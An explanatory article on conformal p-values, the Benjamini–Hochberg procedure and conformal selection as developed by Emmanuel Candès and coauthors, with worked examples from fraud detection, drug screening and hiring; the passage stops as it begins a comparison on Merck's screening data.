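# Emmanuel Candès and coauthors on conformal p-values, outlier testing and conformal selection

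## What is a conformal p-value, and which errors should a shortlist limit?

A conformal p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual a new case looks to a machine-learning model, compared with past cases that the model did not see in training. Statisticians use conformal p-values for outlier detection and shortlisting. In outlier detection, a bank might compare today's card payments with records of normal ones to find those that don't fit and may be fraudulent. In shortlisting, a drug company might use a model that predicts how strongly each compound in a library binds to a disease target to choose the few that its laboratory can test. In both tasks, the model gives every case a score, and someone has to choose a cutoff. Emmanuel Candès, a mathematician and statistician at Stanford University, and his coauthors have developed ways to choose it so that the expected share of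 picks that are wrong stays below a limit set by the user.

Candès is well known for compressed sensing, a theory of how to identify the few variables that matter, out of many, from relatively few measurements. According to Stanford University's *Emmanuel Candès wins Shaw Prize in math* (2026), he shared that year's Shaw Prize in Mathematical Sciences with Camillo De Lellis and now concentrates on the intersection of AI and statistics. The work on outliers appeared in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2022), by Bates, Candès, Lihua Lei, Yaniv Romano and Matteo Sesia. Candès developed the shortlisting method with Ying Jin, who completed her doctorate at Stanford in 2024 under him and Dominik Rothenhäusler. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics (2024) announced an award lecture by Jin on the same subject.

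### Why Candès leaves the black box closed

People call a model a black box when it is too complex to analyse. Statisticians of the early twentieth century made predictions from data with models simple enough that they could work out mathematically how far to trust them. That approach mostly doesn't work for deep neural networks. One response is to study the networks until they become intelligible. Candès declined to "open up the black box" in the abstract of his 2020 talk *Reliable predictions?*, and the abstract for the Simons Foundation's *Mathematics of Deep Learning Seminar* describes the alternative of using general methods that wrap around any model.

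Candès explained the idea at more length in Quanta Magazine's *How Is AI Changing the Science of Prediction?*, an interview recorded a few months before the 2024 US elections. His group treats the outputs of black-box models as statistical objects and makes no assumptions about how the models work. He described a p-value as a measure of how surprised one should be by an outcome. Since a prediction can be surprising just as an experiment can, he wants to convert predictions into p-values. His example was a company with 400 or 500 million compounds and a model that gives each one an affinity score. He said of such models, "I have no idea what they do really", but he can still observe how they perform on molecules outside their training data.

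Candès gave a second reason in the same interview, which was irreproducible science. Researchers now often have an enormous data set before they have a hypothesis, and try one model after another until something works. Candès doesn't object to that freedom, but he wants safeguards so that "a good fraction of what you're reporting is correct." That goal is close to the error rate that the rest of the theory controls.

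More recently he has tied the work to AI safety. In his slides for a conference talk, *What Statistics and AI Offer Each Other?* (2025), he argues that careful thought about what goes into and comes out of AI systems makes them more powerful and safer. Lawrence (2025) circulated an abstract for a Princeton talk with the same title in *Next Week's S.S. Wilks Memorial Seminar in Statistics*. It includes the question of how a user can know whether an AI system automated a task correctly. In Hong Kong, 陳 (2026) reported in *史丹福教授：AI安全是數學挑戰* Candès's view that making AI systems safe is a mathematical challenge and not a software problem. That claim is much broader than conformal p-values can support. They can limit how often a list contains mistakes, but they don't explain why a model makes those mistakes or repair the model.

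### How to compute the p-value

The procedure starts by splitting the past cases in two. For outlier detection all of them should be ordinary cases, which statisticians call inliers. The first part is the training data, from which a model learns what ordinary cases look like. The model then yields a score for any case, and here a smaller score is stronger evidence that the case is an outlier. The second part is the calibration data: cases held out from training, whose scores serve as the yardstick for new ones. The new cases are the test points. If there are n calibration cases, the conformal p-value of a test point is

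p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases. A payment that scores lower than all of them gets a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. A payment with 11 calibration scores below its own gets 12/20, or 0.60, which is too high to flag it as unusual.

Bates and colleagues motivate the formula by imagining that the user knows the exact distribution of scores among ordinary cases. The p-value of a new case would then be the proportion of ordinary cases that score as low or lower. Nobody knows that distribution, so the formula uses the calibration scores instead. The added 1 in the numerator and the denominator counts the new case itself. Without it, a payment that scored below all 19 calibration cases would have a p-value of zero, even though an honest customer's payment has a one in twenty chance of scoring that low.

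This last figure comes from a ranking argument, which is central to the method. The argument assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are compounds that a chemist draws at random from a finite library without replacement, even though the draws are not independent. Compounds that the chemist picked because their structures looked promising are not exchangeable with the rest of the library.

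Suppose we rank an ordinary new payment's score among the 19 calibration scores, from lowest to highest. The model was trained on none of these twenty payments, so it scores them all in the same way. If no two scores are equal, the new one is therefore equally likely to be in any of the twenty positions. Its p-value is its position divided by 20. It has a 1/20 chance of ranking first, which gives a p-value of 0.05, and a 2/20 chance of ranking first or second, which gives a p-value of 0.10 or less. For any threshold t, an ordinary case has a p-value at or below t with probability at most t. Statisticians call a p-value with this property valid.

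Ties don't invalidate the p-value, because the formula counts calibration scores equal to the new one as if they were lower, which can only raise the p-value. Reusing the training data for calibration would invalidate the argument, however. A model may have partly memorised its training cases, so they would tend to look more ordinary than a new case of the same kind, and honest customers would get p-values that are too small.

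The argument holds for any model, good or bad. Even a model that assigned scores at random would produce valid p-values, though useless ones. The data also don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues created the conformal framework, and Candès's slides credit their 1999 work with its basic guarantee for prediction intervals. In a keynote abstract, *Conformal Prediction in 2023*, Candès stressed that the framework assumes exchangeable data but no particular distribution. Exchangeability fails if the bank's customers change their habits after the calibration period, because the new payments then no longer rank fairly against the old ones.

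The probability in the guarantee is also averaged over the calibration sets that a bank might have collected, although the bank has only one.

### Which errors to limit

A valid p-value limits the chance of error for one case, but not the share of errors in a list. Suppose a bank checks 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and flags every payment with a p-value of 0.05 or less. About 5% of the 9,900 legitimate payments, or 495, will be flagged by chance. Even if the bank also flags every fraud, about 83% of the 595 flagged payments will be legitimate. This can happen when every p-value is valid, because legitimate payments are so common that 5% of them outnumber the frauds.

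Selecting compounds by their prediction intervals can also mislead, as a drug-discovery example in Candès's slides shows. Each interval is a range that should contain a compound's true activity, and a natural approach is to keep the compounds whose whole interval lies above the threshold of interest. In the example, the intervals miss the true activity for only 1% of all compounds but for more than 30% of those kept. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Choosing compounds with high predictions also favours those whose predictions were too high.

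The share of errors therefore has to be a share of the list. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the number of wrong picks divided by the number of picks, and it is defined as zero if the list is empty. For the bank, a wrong pick is a legitimate payment, and for the drug company, it is a compound that is not active enough. Nobody can compute the FDP when the decision is made, because that would require knowing which picks are wrong. A method can instead control the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the average of the FDP over repetitions of the whole procedure with fresh data.

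Bates and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that when a system labels a transaction as suspicious, someone may have to review it by hand and perhaps contact the customer. Limiting the FDR keeps most of that effort from being wasted. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory with a fixed budget. It applies much less well when a single wrong pick would be a disaster, because limiting the FDR still allows some wrong picks.

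The FDR also doesn't count the cases that a method misses, so a method that never selects anything has an FDR of zero. Power measures the average share of the true outliers or good candidates that a method finds, and it depends on the quality of the model. A model that separates frauds from honest payments well gives the frauds small p-values, which lets the method find them. The dice-rolling model has almost no power, even though its p-values are valid.

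### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard rule for controlling the FDR. The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure takes m p-values and a level q, the highest FDR the user will accept. It finds the largest number k for which at least k of the p-values are at most qk/m, and selects the cases with those p-values. If there is no such k, it selects nothing.

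This example uses the same 19 calibration cases, with five test points and q = 0.2. The test points have 0, 0, 1, 2 and 11 calibration scores below theirs, and no scores are tied.

| k | Calibration scores below | p-value | Cutoff qk/m | p-value within cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 | yes |
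| 5 | 11 | 0.60 | 0.20 | no |

The largest k that meets the condition is 4, so BH selects the first four cases. The first row's failure doesn't change this, because BH uses the largest k that passes, even if smaller ones fail.

A rough calculation explains the cutoffs. An ordinary case has a p-value at or below 0.16 with probability at most 0.16, so even if all five cases were ordinary, we would expect at most 0.8 of them to have p-values that low. Four cases did, and 0.8 expected errors in a list of four is 20%, the level q. This is not a proof, because the same data determine both the cutoff and the list. The usual proof assumes independent p-values. These five are dependent because they share one set of calibration scores, but Bates and colleagues proved that the BH guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence.

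The older Bonferroni correction uses a single cutoff, q/m, which here is 0.04. It limits the probability of even one wrong pick to q, a much stricter standard. It cannot select any of the five cases here, however unusual they are, because the smallest p-value that 19 calibration cases can produce is 0.05. The difference grows with the number of tests. For 10,000 payments at q = 0.1, Bonferroni needs at least 99,999 calibration cases to flag anything. If 100 of the payments score below every calibration case, BH can flag them with 999 calibration cases.

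BH gains this because its cutoff depends on all the p-values together. If the other four test points had all had p-values of 0.60, the first would have stayed off the list, even with the same p-value of 0.05. A p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence when it is the only small one among five, but it becomes stronger evidence when three others are also small.

The level q = 0.2 limits the average FDP over repetitions to 20%, but a particular list can exceed that. One wrong pick in a list of four, for example, gives an FDP of 25%. A method whose lists are perfect 80 times in 100 and entirely wrong the other 20 times has an FDR of 20%, and so does a method whose every list is exactly one-fifth wrong. If all the test points are ordinary, any nonempty list is entirely wrong, so control at 0.2 means that BH produces a nonempty list at most one time in five.

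Candès's own summaries are sometimes looser than this. In the Quanta interview he described a shortlist of molecules of which "you're guaranteed that 80%" are of interest, and his slides explain FDR control as meaning that 90% of the selected drugs are active and 90% of the selected language-model outputs are trustworthy. These statements are right about the average over many shortlists, but they overstate the assurance for a company that spends its whole laboratory budget on one shortlist.

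## How can many cases be tested for outliers at once?

A bank that tests thousands of payments compares them all with the same calibration cases, so a quirk of those cases affects every p-value. If the calibration set happens to contain unusually few odd-looking payments, fewer of them look as odd as any given new payment, and every new payment gets a smaller p-value than it should. Many methods for combining p-values assume that they are independent, and Bates and colleagues worked out which of these methods remain valid when the p-values share a calibration set.

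Candès and his coauthors calculated that the p-values of any two ordinary test points have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, the correlation is about 0.001. Whether a correlation this small matters depends on how a method uses the p-values.

### Where the dependence does harm

Fisher's combination test checks whether a batch contains any outliers, without identifying them. It adds up −2 log p over the m cases, so small p-values contribute most and a large total is evidence of outliers. If every case is ordinary and the p-values are independent, the total follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which gives the cutoff.

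Shared calibration data make the total vary more than that. The correlation between any two cases is tiny, but there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and together they multiply the variance of the total by about 1 + m/n. With three times as many test points as calibration points, the variance is four times as large and the standard deviation is twice as large. A cutoff meant to lie 1.64 standard deviations above the mean then lies 0.82 above it. In large samples, a nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5%, and it approaches 50% as m/n grows. These figures are averages over calibration sets. At a ratio of three to one, the worst tenth of calibration sets give false alarms at least 71.7% of the time.

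The total should be about 2m when there are no outliers. Bates and colleagues also found that dividing its distance from 2m by √(1 + m/n) restores the intended error rate in large samples.

### Why the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee survives

Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the BH procedure controls the FDR even when the p-values are dependent, if they satisfy positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the ordinary test points. Call a set of p-value lists "increasing" if raising any p-value in a list never takes the list out of the set. For example, the lists in which every p-value exceeds 0.1 form an increasing set. PRDS means that, for any ordinary test point and any increasing set, the probability that the p-values fall in the set never goes down as that test point's p-value goes up.

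The earlier example, which ranked one ordinary payment among 19 calibration scores, shows why conformal p-values have this property. If the payment ranks fourth-lowest instead of third-lowest while the twenty values stay the same, its p-value rises from 0.15 to 0.20. The calibration set then contains the third-lowest value instead of the fourth-lowest, so one calibration score is lower and the others are unchanged. For every other test point, the number of calibration scores at or below its score either stays the same or rises, and its p-value does the same. A larger p-value for one ordinary case therefore goes with equal or larger p-values for the rest.

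The theorem assumes that the ordinary test points are independent of one another and of the calibration data. The outliers may depend on one another, as frauds by the same gang would. Under these conditions, BH at level q has an FDR of at most q times the share of test points that are ordinary. If q is 0.2 and 90% of the test points are ordinary, the limit is 0.18. Roughly speaking, the limit holds despite the dependence created by the shared calibration set because an unlucky set can fill a list with errors, but the FDP of that list can't exceed 1.

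The same result shows that BH is stricter than it has to be when many test points are outliers. Storey's correction recovers the slack by estimating the share of ordinary cases. Outliers tend to have small p-values, so most p-values above some value λ, such as 0.5, come from ordinary cases. The estimated share is

(1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ)),

and BH then runs at q divided by this estimate. If 400 of 1,000 p-values exceed 0.5, the estimate is about 0.8, and a user who wants an FDR of 0.2 can run BH at about 0.25. PRDS alone isn't enough to make this safe. Bates and colleagues proved that it is safe for conformal p-values if λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1), with a proof that uses the fact that these p-values can't be arbitrarily small.

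The BH result can also be derived without PRDS. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, studied a procedure that selects exactly the same cases as BH. It ranks the calibration and test scores together, starts with every test point on the list, and tightens the cutoff step by step. If K test points and V calibration cases lie within the cutoff, the estimated FDP is m(V + 1)/((n + 1)K), and the procedure stops as soon as this is at most q. In the earlier example with five test points and 19 calibration cases, the list of four has two calibration cases within its cutoff. The estimate is therefore 5 × 3/(20 × 4), or about 0.19, just under the limit of 0.2.

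Mary and Roquain's proof assumes only that the calibration cases and ordinary test points are exchangeable and that the outliers are independent of them. Asaf Weinstein and colleagues had already proved the same upper limit on the FDR in 2017, for a different problem, and Mary and Roquain added a lower limit. The two limits are equal when q(n + 1)/m is a whole number, and the FDR is then exactly q times the share of ordinary cases. Mary and Roquain applied the method to a search for faint galaxies in the early Universe, with about 3.3 million test points and as many calibration values.

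### A guarantee for one calibration set

These guarantees are all marginal, meaning they average over possible calibration sets. A bank that pays to verify one set of payments and relies on it for years may reasonably want to know whether the guarantee holds for that particular set.

For a fixed threshold t, the false positive rate is the chance that a new ordinary case gets a p-value at or below t. This rate depends on the calibration set. Across calibration sets, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)t rounded down. This is because an ordinary case gets such a p-value when it scores below the ℓ-th lowest calibration score, and the share of ordinary cases below that score has the same distribution as the ℓ-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1.

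With 999 calibration cases and a threshold of t = 0.1, the false positive rate averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.009. At t = 0.01, it averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.003, almost a third of the average. The relative error is largest at low thresholds, which BH uses when outliers are rare. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 calibration cases, it is quite possible for a threshold of 0.01 to have a false positive rate above 0.015.

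They fix this by raising the p-values enough to satisfy a calibration-conditional guarantee. The user chooses a failure probability δ, such as 10%. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the adjusted p-values are valid at every threshold at once. They need to be valid at every threshold because BH chooses its cutoff after seeing the data.

The adjustment starts from n random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from smallest to largest. The user finds limits b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sorted number lies below its own limit. The user then replaces a conformal p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. This works because a case with that p-value scores below the i-th lowest calibration score. Its ideal p-value, the true share of ordinary cases that score as low as it does, is therefore no larger than the i-th sorted number, which is below bᵢ.

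Many sets of limits would do, and the best ones barely raise small p-values, because those decide what gets selected. A standard confidence band, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, adds the same amount to every p-value. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, it adds about 0.039, which would swamp a p-value of 0.001. Bates and colleagues compare three better options:

- The Simes version uses an inequality that is exact for any n. In the same setting it raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of about 0.025 to 0.0377.
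- The asymptotic version raises the smallest p-value to about 0.0041 and is tighter for moderately small ones, but its guarantee is only approximate unless n is large.
- The Monte Carlo version takes the lower of the Simes curve and an asymptotic curve, after using simulation to set the second curve so that the pair has the intended failure probability. It is valid for finite n and usually loses less power than the Simes version when there are many outliers to find.

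Once the calibration set is fixed, the adjusted p-values of different test points are independent. A user can therefore apply any method designed for independent p-values, including Fisher's test, and it will be valid with probability at least 1 − δ.

### What the adjustment costs on real data

Bates and colleagues tested both kinds of p-value on seven benchmark data sets. Their model was an isolation forest, which scores a case by how few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. They divided the ordinary cases at random into training, calibration and test data, with at most 2,000 calibration cases, and made 10% of each test set outliers. They used BH with Storey's correction at a nominal FDR of 0.2, and the Monte Carlo adjustment with δ = 10%. For each choice of training and calibration data, they averaged the FDP over 100 test sets to estimate the FDR for a user with those data.

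| Data set | p-values | Mean FDR | 90th percentile of FDR | Mean power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | marginal | 0.191 | 0.228 | 0.679 |
| Credit card | adjusted | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.611 |
| Digits | marginal | 0.202 | 0.266 | 0.417 |
| Digits | adjusted | 0.052 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Shuttle | marginal | 0.196 | 0.228 | 0.981 |
| Shuttle | adjusted | 0.163 | 0.198 | 0.980 |

With marginal p-values, the mean FDR was close to 0.2 or below it, as the theory predicts. But a tenth of the simulated users of the Digits data had an FDR of 0.266 or more. The adjustment, which protects against an unlucky calibration set, lowered the 90th percentile to about 0.2 or less on all three data sets, but its effect on power varied widely. On Shuttle it reduced power by almost nothing, probably because the outliers there score so far from ordinary cases that they are still detected after their p-values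 increase. On Digits it cut power from 0.417 to 0.096, a loss of more than three-quarters of the detections. The adjustment is a poor choice there unless false alarms are very harmful. Bates and colleagues leave the choice to the user.

Power fell less when they tested whole batches with Fisher's method at a nominal FDR of 0.1. On Digits, it fell from 0.968 to 0.814. On the ALOI data set, they did not detect a measurable share of the individual outliers with either kind of p-value.

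### When the calibration set is small

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however strange the case. Suppose a bank has 999 calibration cases, 1,000 test points and q = 0.1. To select k cases, BH needs k p-values at or below k/10,000. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, so BH selects either at least ten cases or none. If the test points are one blatant fraud and 999 honest payments, BH won't select the fraud. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that methods with an explicit model of the data may have more power when outliers are strong but rare.

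The direct solution is more calibration data, and Mary and Roquain estimated how much is needed. If the data contain k outliers that BH could detect with perfect knowledge of the ordinary scores, then about m/(qk) calibration cases are enough to do nearly as well. In the example above, that is 10,000 cases for one such outlier and 100 cases for a hundred. They also proved that when n is much smaller than m, no procedure that relies on the same scores, whether BH or another, can control the FDR and always come close to the power available with perfect knowledge.

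Random numbers can produce p-values below the usual minimum, but they don't make up for the shortage of information. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, analysed a method that replaces each p-value with a random draw between it and the next lower possible value. The blatant fraud would get a random p-value between 0 and 0.001. If no other p-value is small, BH selects the fraud when the draw is at most 0.0001, which happens one time in ten. Deng and Fu proved that BH still controls the FDR if every case gets its own independent draw. Giving the lowest draws to the cases with the most extreme scores breaks that guarantee. In their simulations with 19 calibration cases, 1,000 test points and a nominal FDR of 0.05, doing so produced FDRs of 0.31 and 0.36.

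### When the reference data contain outliers

The method assumes that every calibration case is ordinary, but a bank's records of normal payments probably include some frauds that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, showed that such contamination usually makes the test too cautious. Hidden frauds tend to have extreme scores, so they make a new payment look less unusual and raise its p-value. The test then raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer frauds. The error rate can exceed its limit only if the hidden outliers look more ordinary than the ordinary cases, which might happen if an adversary planted them. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for physics, and adds that the protection can also fail if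 outliers get into the data used to train the score.

Bashari and colleagues clean a contaminated calibration set by having the 50 most suspicious cases labelled and removing only the confirmed outliers, a method they call Label-Trim. Deleting suspicious cases without checking them also removes ordinary cases with unusual scores, which makes new ordinary cases look stranger than they are. Bashari's team tested the method on nine data sets, six of them made of images. On those six, with 3% contamination and a target false positive rate of 1% for each case, the rate was 0.5% with the untouched calibration data, 2.7% after deleting suspicious cases unchecked, and 1% with Label-Trim. Label-Trim also found about 1.5 times as many outliers as calibrating on the untouched data, and almost as many as perfectly clean data would allow. Labelling 50 cases at random and calibrating on the ordinary ones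 among them found no outliers, because 50 cases can't produce a p-value below 1/51.

That left open how to use a small clean set alongside a large doubtful one. In *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose running the test on the clean data at level α, on the clean data at a looser level α + ε, and on all the data at level α. Their method flags a case if the strict clean test does, or if both of the other tests do. The error rate can't exceed α + ε, however bad the doubtful data are. But when many cases are tested at once, the method limits the probability of making at least one wrong pick (or at least some larger fixed number), not the FDR.

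### From the average to the list in hand

Even a calibration-conditional FDR guarantee covers only the average over future test sets, so the list from any one test set can contain a larger share of errors. The guarantee also requires the user to fix the target level q beforehand. It no longer holds if an analyst tries q = 0.05, finds too few cases and moves to 0.1.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems with an upper bound on the FDP itself. The bound holds at all p-value thresholds simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so the analyst can see every possible list before choosing one.

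The bound works because conformal p-values depend only on ranks. If all the cases are ordinary and there are no ties, the joint distribution of the p-values is therefore the same for every data set and model with the same n and m. A computer can draw n + m random numbers, treat them as scores, and record what share of the resulting p-values falls below each threshold. After many repetitions, it computes a curve that this share stays under at all thresholds at once with 90% probability. Multiplying the curve by m gives a limit on the number of wrong picks at each threshold. If the limit is 18 wrong picks and the list has 90 cases, the FDP is at most 20%. Song and colleagues tighten the bound by estimating how many test points are ordinary, and by using the fact that adding five cases to a list can't add more than five errors.

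In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test points, 10% of them outliers, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. A version for shortlisting held in 92 of 100 runs on a data set of 30,060 pairs of drugs and disease targets. Song and colleagues also used those data to imitate an analyst who raises q in steps of 0.05 until the list includes at least 5% of the candidates. The final q was lower than the actual FDP, while the new bound stayed above it. Because the bound covers every threshold, it can be loose at any particular one, including the one BH would choose. It also requires exchangeable data.

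## How can candidates be selected before their outcomes are known?

A bank can score a payment in full because the score depends only on facts the bank already has. A drug company looking for active compounds, however, doesn't know how active each new compound is. It has a model's predictions, and its laboratory has measured the activity of past compounds.

The company could use conformal prediction sets to choose compounds. If a compound is either active or inactive, a 90% prediction set is a list of labels that includes the true one with probability at least 90%. The company would pick the compounds whose set contains only "active". Jin's *Model-free selective inference and applications to drug discovery* quotes a 2017 drug-discovery paper that recommends a similar method.

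### Why 90% coverage can produce 80% errors

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) used prediction sets to pick active compounds from 41,127 whose activity against HIV was already known. About 3% were active. The 90% prediction sets included the true label almost exactly 90% of the time, but about 80% of the compounds picked were inactive, which is another example of the winner's curse. Even with 99% sets, more than 35% of the picks were inactive.

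Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Out of 1,000 compounds, about 30 are active, and 90% prediction sets can be wrong for 100 of them. In this experiment, every set contained either "active" alone or both labels. A set with both labels is never wrong, so all 100 errors are inactive compounds labelled "active". Even if all 30 active compounds also get that label, the wrong picks make up 100 of 130, or 77%. The same calculation for 50% sets gives 94%, and Jin reports an actual rate of 95%.

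The coverage guarantee is an average over all compounds. Most of the successes come from sets that contain both labels, which are always right but don't help the company choose. Once the company discards the compounds with these sets, it keeps all of the errors and few of the successes.

### Substituting the threshold for the unseen outcome

Conformal selection, Jin and Candès's alternative, tests for each candidate the hypothesis that its unseen outcome Y is at most a threshold c. Selecting a candidate is a mistake if its hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is random because it concerns the outcome of one randomly drawn candidate, whereas statistical hypotheses usually concern fixed quantities, such as a drug's average effect.

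The score now depends on both a candidate's features and an outcome. It must be monotone, meaning that a higher outcome never lowers the score if the features stay the same. A simple choice is the outcome minus the model's prediction. The company computes this score for each calibration compound using the measured outcome. Candidates don't have measured outcomes yet, so the company uses c instead. It then ranks each candidate's score among the calibration scores to get a p-value, as in outlier detection, and applies BH at level q.

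Suppose a compound needs an activity above 7 and the model predicts 9 for one candidate. Its score is 7 − 9 = −2. If the candidate's true activity is 7 or lower, the model has overrated it by at least 2. A calibration compound scores −2 or lower if its measured activity was at least 2 below its prediction, so the p-value is roughly the share of calibration compounds that the model overrated by at least 2.

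This p-value is also the smallest error level at which a one-sided prediction interval for the candidate lies entirely above c. So conformal selection uses the same information as prediction intervals but differs in its cutoff, which BH adjusts to the whole batch.

The threshold can differ between candidates and can be random. A clinic might look for patients whose cholesterol next month will exceed today's reading, even if its records of past patients lack the earlier reading. In a randomised trial, researchers might look for treated patients who would have done better without treatment. They can't observe both outcomes for one patient, but they can use the untreated patients as calibration data and each treated patient's actual outcome as the threshold. But the threshold must not depend on the calibration data, because that could invalidate the guarantee.

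### Why the guarantee holds

If the company could see a candidate's true outcome and use it in the score, the ranking argument would apply and the resulting "oracle" p-value would be valid. The company uses c instead. A bad candidate's true outcome is at most c, so this substitution can't lower its score or its p-value below the oracle values. A good candidate's p-value may be smaller than the oracle one, but selecting a good candidate isn't an error.

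The probability that a candidate is both bad and has a p-value at or below t is therefore at most t. This is weaker than ordinary validity, which would limit the share of bad candidates that have such p-values to t, but it is enough to control the FDR.

Each bad candidate in a list of k adds 1/k to the FDP, and BH selects a candidate only if its p-value is at most qk/m. If k were fixed in advance, a candidate would be both bad and selected with probability at most qk/m. Its expected contribution to the FDP would be at most (qk/m) × (1/k) = q/m, so the expected FDP across all m candidates would be at most q.

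In reality, k depends on the same data as the p-values, so Jin and Candès replace one bad pick's p-value with its oracle version. This lowers the p-value of a candidate already on the BH list, so the list does not change. They show that the resulting p-values have the PRDS property, the positive dependence that also lets BH control the false discovery rate in outlier detection. Each contribution is therefore at most q/m even though k is random.

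The theorem covers independent draws from one distribution. A second proof, which doesn't use PRDS, extends it to exchangeable data. Both guarantees are marginal.

### Five candidates and two ways to calibrate

The choice of score affects power but not the guarantee. With the simple score, a past compound can raise a candidate's p-value even though it was a success. Suppose a past compound had an activity of 8, above the threshold of 7, and a prediction of 10.5. It raises the candidate's p-value because its score of −2.5 is lower than the candidate's −2.

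The "clipped" score prevents this. It gives every past compound that proved active a score too high to increase any candidate's p-value, and ranks the inactive ones by their predictions alone. Each candidate's p-value then depends on how many inactive compounds the model ranked above it. The active compounds still count towards the n + 1 in the denominator.

The five p-values from the bank example can now describe five candidate compounds. Of the 19 calibration compounds, 12 are inactive, and q is again 0.2.

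| Candidate | Inactive compounds ranked higher | p-value from all 19 | p-value from the 12 inactive | BH cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.154 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.231 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.60 | 0.923 | 0.20 |

With all 19 compounds, BH selects the first four candidates. If the company calibrates on the 12 inactive compounds alone, the p-value becomes (1 + count)/13, and BH selects only two.

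These numbers also show why the p-values from all 19 limit the joint probability that a candidate is inactive and gets a low p-value. An inactive candidate is equally likely to take any of 13 places among the inactive compounds, so it comes first with probability 1/13, or 0.077, and then gets a p-value of 0.05. Inactive candidates therefore get this p-value more than 5% of the time. But if 13 in 20 candidates are inactive, the probability that a candidate is inactive and gets this p-value is 13/20 × 1/13, which is 0.05.

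Calibrating on the inactive compounds alone is the same as the outlier test, with inactive compounds as the inliers. It has less power but a stronger guarantee, because the FDR is at most q whatever the mix of active and inactive candidates in the batch. Using all 19 compounds is equivalent to running that stricter test at q × 20/13, or about 0.31. This resembles Storey's correction, except that the estimated share of bad candidates comes from the calibration labels. Using all 19 works if new candidates are active about as often as past ones. If a batch has no active compounds, the chance of selecting anything is at most 31% with all 19 compounds and at most 20% with the inactive ones alone.

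Jin and Candès simulated eight settings with q = 0.1, and the clipped score had the most power in all eight. The simple score had less power than both the clipped score and calibration on bad cases alone. But the simple score can be used more widely, because clipping requires a threshold for every past case, which the trial example doesn't have.

### HIV compounds, job applicants and drug targets

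For the main HIV experiment, Jin and Candès used 60% of the compounds to train a small neural network, 20% for calibration and 20%, about 8,200, as candidates. They repeated this with 100 random splits. The averages for the clipped score were:

| q | FDR | Power | Compounds selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 26.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.174 | 64.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.410 | 240 |

The FDR was just below its limit at each level. At q = 0.1, the typical list had about 26 compounds, and about 24 of them were active, compared with about one in a random choice of 26. But those 24 were only 8% of all the active compounds. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 added about 176 compounds, roughly 70 of them active, which could be worthwhile if laboratory tests are cheap.

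The low power is mostly due to weak predictions. The network trained for only three passes through the data, and Jin and Candès note that a better network might find more active compounds. No method can regularly select compounds at q = 0.1 unless the features identify a group that is about 90% active. Calibrating on the inactive compounds alone made little difference, with 24.8 compounds selected at q = 0.1, because nearly all the compounds were inactive.

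It made much more difference in a test on 215 job applicants, where a model used education, work experience, gender and other features to predict who would be offered a job. All versions controlled the FDR at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.2 and 0.5, conformal selection found almost all of the applicants who got offers, while calibrating only on rejected applicants had much lower power and less stable results.

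Jin and Candès treated a job offer as a perfect measure of whether someone was qualified. This makes the method easier to test, but recruiters should be wary of it. If past recruiters unfairly rejected qualified people, the method counts similar people as wrong picks, and the FDR guarantee doesn't correct this. The guarantee also protects the employer's time more than it protects applicants. Jin and Candès suggest that an employer concerned about fairness could reverse the outcome and limit the share of qualified people among those it screens out.

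A third test used 30,060 pairs of drugs and protein targets, which Song and colleagues later used to test their FDP bound. Binding strength is continuous, and each target's threshold was the 70th, 80th or 90th percentile of its binding strengths in the training data. The FDR stayed within its limit in every setting, and the clipped score again had more power. At q = 0.1, however, the share of errors varied noticeably from split to split.

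### A comparison on Merck's data

Bai, Tang and colleagues at McGill University and the drug company Merck compared conformal selection with an earlier method, eCounterscreen, in *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery* (2024), which appeared in a chemistry journal in 2025. eCounterscreen estimates the likely error of each prediction, then uses past data to find a cutoff that accounts for this uncertainty.

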